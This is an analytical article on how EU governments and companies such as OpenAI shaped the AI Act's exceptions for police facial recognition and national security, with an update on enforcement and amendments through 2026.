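Euronews' *EU governments' hypocrisy is on full display over dangerous police AI* (2023), an opinion piece against the exceptions, summarized the case for them as the view that prohibitions are "too blunt an instrument" and that safeguards are enough. Investigate Europe's documents show ambassadors making the case in private. Denmark's ambassador said that any ban must be proportionate and apply only where there was a risk of discrimination. Spain's called predictive policing "an important tool for the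 effective work of law enforcement". France wanted police to be able to search for people by a badge or accessory that showed their religion or politics, if those people were involved in violent extremism or presented a terrorist risk.

The governments' argument is most persuasive for something like a kidnapping. If police have a photograph of an abducted child and cameras in every station, a total ban would stop them from using the photograph to search the camera footage while the child might still be nearby. Amnesty replied that its research in New York City, Hyderabad and the occupied Palestinian territories proved that no safeguards can prevent the harm. But police in those places work under different laws, so the research can't show that the EU's safeguards would fail. The governments' argument is much weaker for national security, because there the Act removes the safeguards that are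 supposed to make the technology acceptable. The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, so the Act would probably have contained some exclusion anyway, but it didn't have to be so broad.

### Who weakened the Act?

Investigate Europe analysed more than 100 documents from closed meetings of the member states' ambassadors, and on surveillance they support the column's headline. In November 2022 France's representative said that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs", and Italy, Hungary, Sweden and five other countries later supported France. A year later France and six others asked for a longer list of crimes that would justify live facial recognition, and Greece wanted prisons and border zones left out of any ban. An official at the final talks recalled that the negotiators were already exhausted when they reached the prohibitions at six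 in the morning. Even EDRi admitted, though, that the conditions for live recognition were narrower than the governments had wanted.

Ropek thought leaders had "chosen to ignore" the most dangerous uses of AI, but EPIC's *EU Lawmakers Clinch Deal on Landmark Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2023) lists the police and national security exceptions as one of two issues that stalled the last month of talks. The Parliament entered the talks with an unconditional ban on live facial recognition, but gave way. A better explanation for the exceptions is that governments were writing rules for their own police and wanted to keep the tools. It may also matter that political leaders often use "AI safety" to mean future dangers, whereas facial recognition can do harm now, even when it works as its owners intend.

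Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, used European Commission records to show that OpenAI had argued in 2022 against treating general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk. In a white paper sent to officials that September, OpenAI opposed an amendment covering any system whose text or images could pass for authentic human work. The version Parliament approved in June 2023 left the amendment out and gave makers of large models a shorter list of duties. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights. OpenAI replied that policymakers had requested its comments and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI.

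Microsoft and Google were pressing for much the same thing, so it's impossible to tell from the records how much of the change OpenAI caused. The argument also had some merit, because the same model can write a birthday poem or screen job applicants, and the risk depends on the use. But it fits badly with Altman's public calls for regulation, and OpenAI went further by asking for exemptions in education and employment, saying that drafting exam questions or job descriptions shouldn't count as high-risk.

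No article by Ropek on this lobbying is available, and the December column doesn't mention it. The story would have suited his view of Silicon Valley but complicated the column, since governments and companies sometimes wanted the same thing. In November 2023, for example, France warned the other states that companies might relocate if the Act did not permit wider use of the technologies. The final Act also lets companies judge for themselves whether some of their systems are high-risk. In a paper that Investigate Europe obtained, the Parliament's legal service criticized this for leaving companies "a high level of subjectivity".

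### The police provisions in late 2026

The bans, including the one on live facial recognition, have applied since 2 February 2025, but enforcement began only on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that no authority had announced any action under the bans in their first year.

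In May 2026 the Commission reported that most of the member states it consulted saw no need to change the list of prohibited practices, mainly because they had so little experience of it. Some respondents to a public consultation wanted to ban emotion recognition in sensitive areas such as migration. The Commission declined for now, citing a lack of evidence that the high-risk rules were failing to protect people there. Such evidence could hardly have existed, because those rules had not yet started to apply.

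An amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 where those systems are used in biometrics, border control and, according to the National Law Review, law enforcement. Police searches of recorded footage and police use of emotion recognition will therefore not be subject to these rules for at least another year. The amendment also added a ninth prohibited practice, AI that makes child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, effective 2 December 2026. None of the changes the Commission lists alters the exceptions for live facial recognition or stops European companies from exporting systems they may not sell at home.
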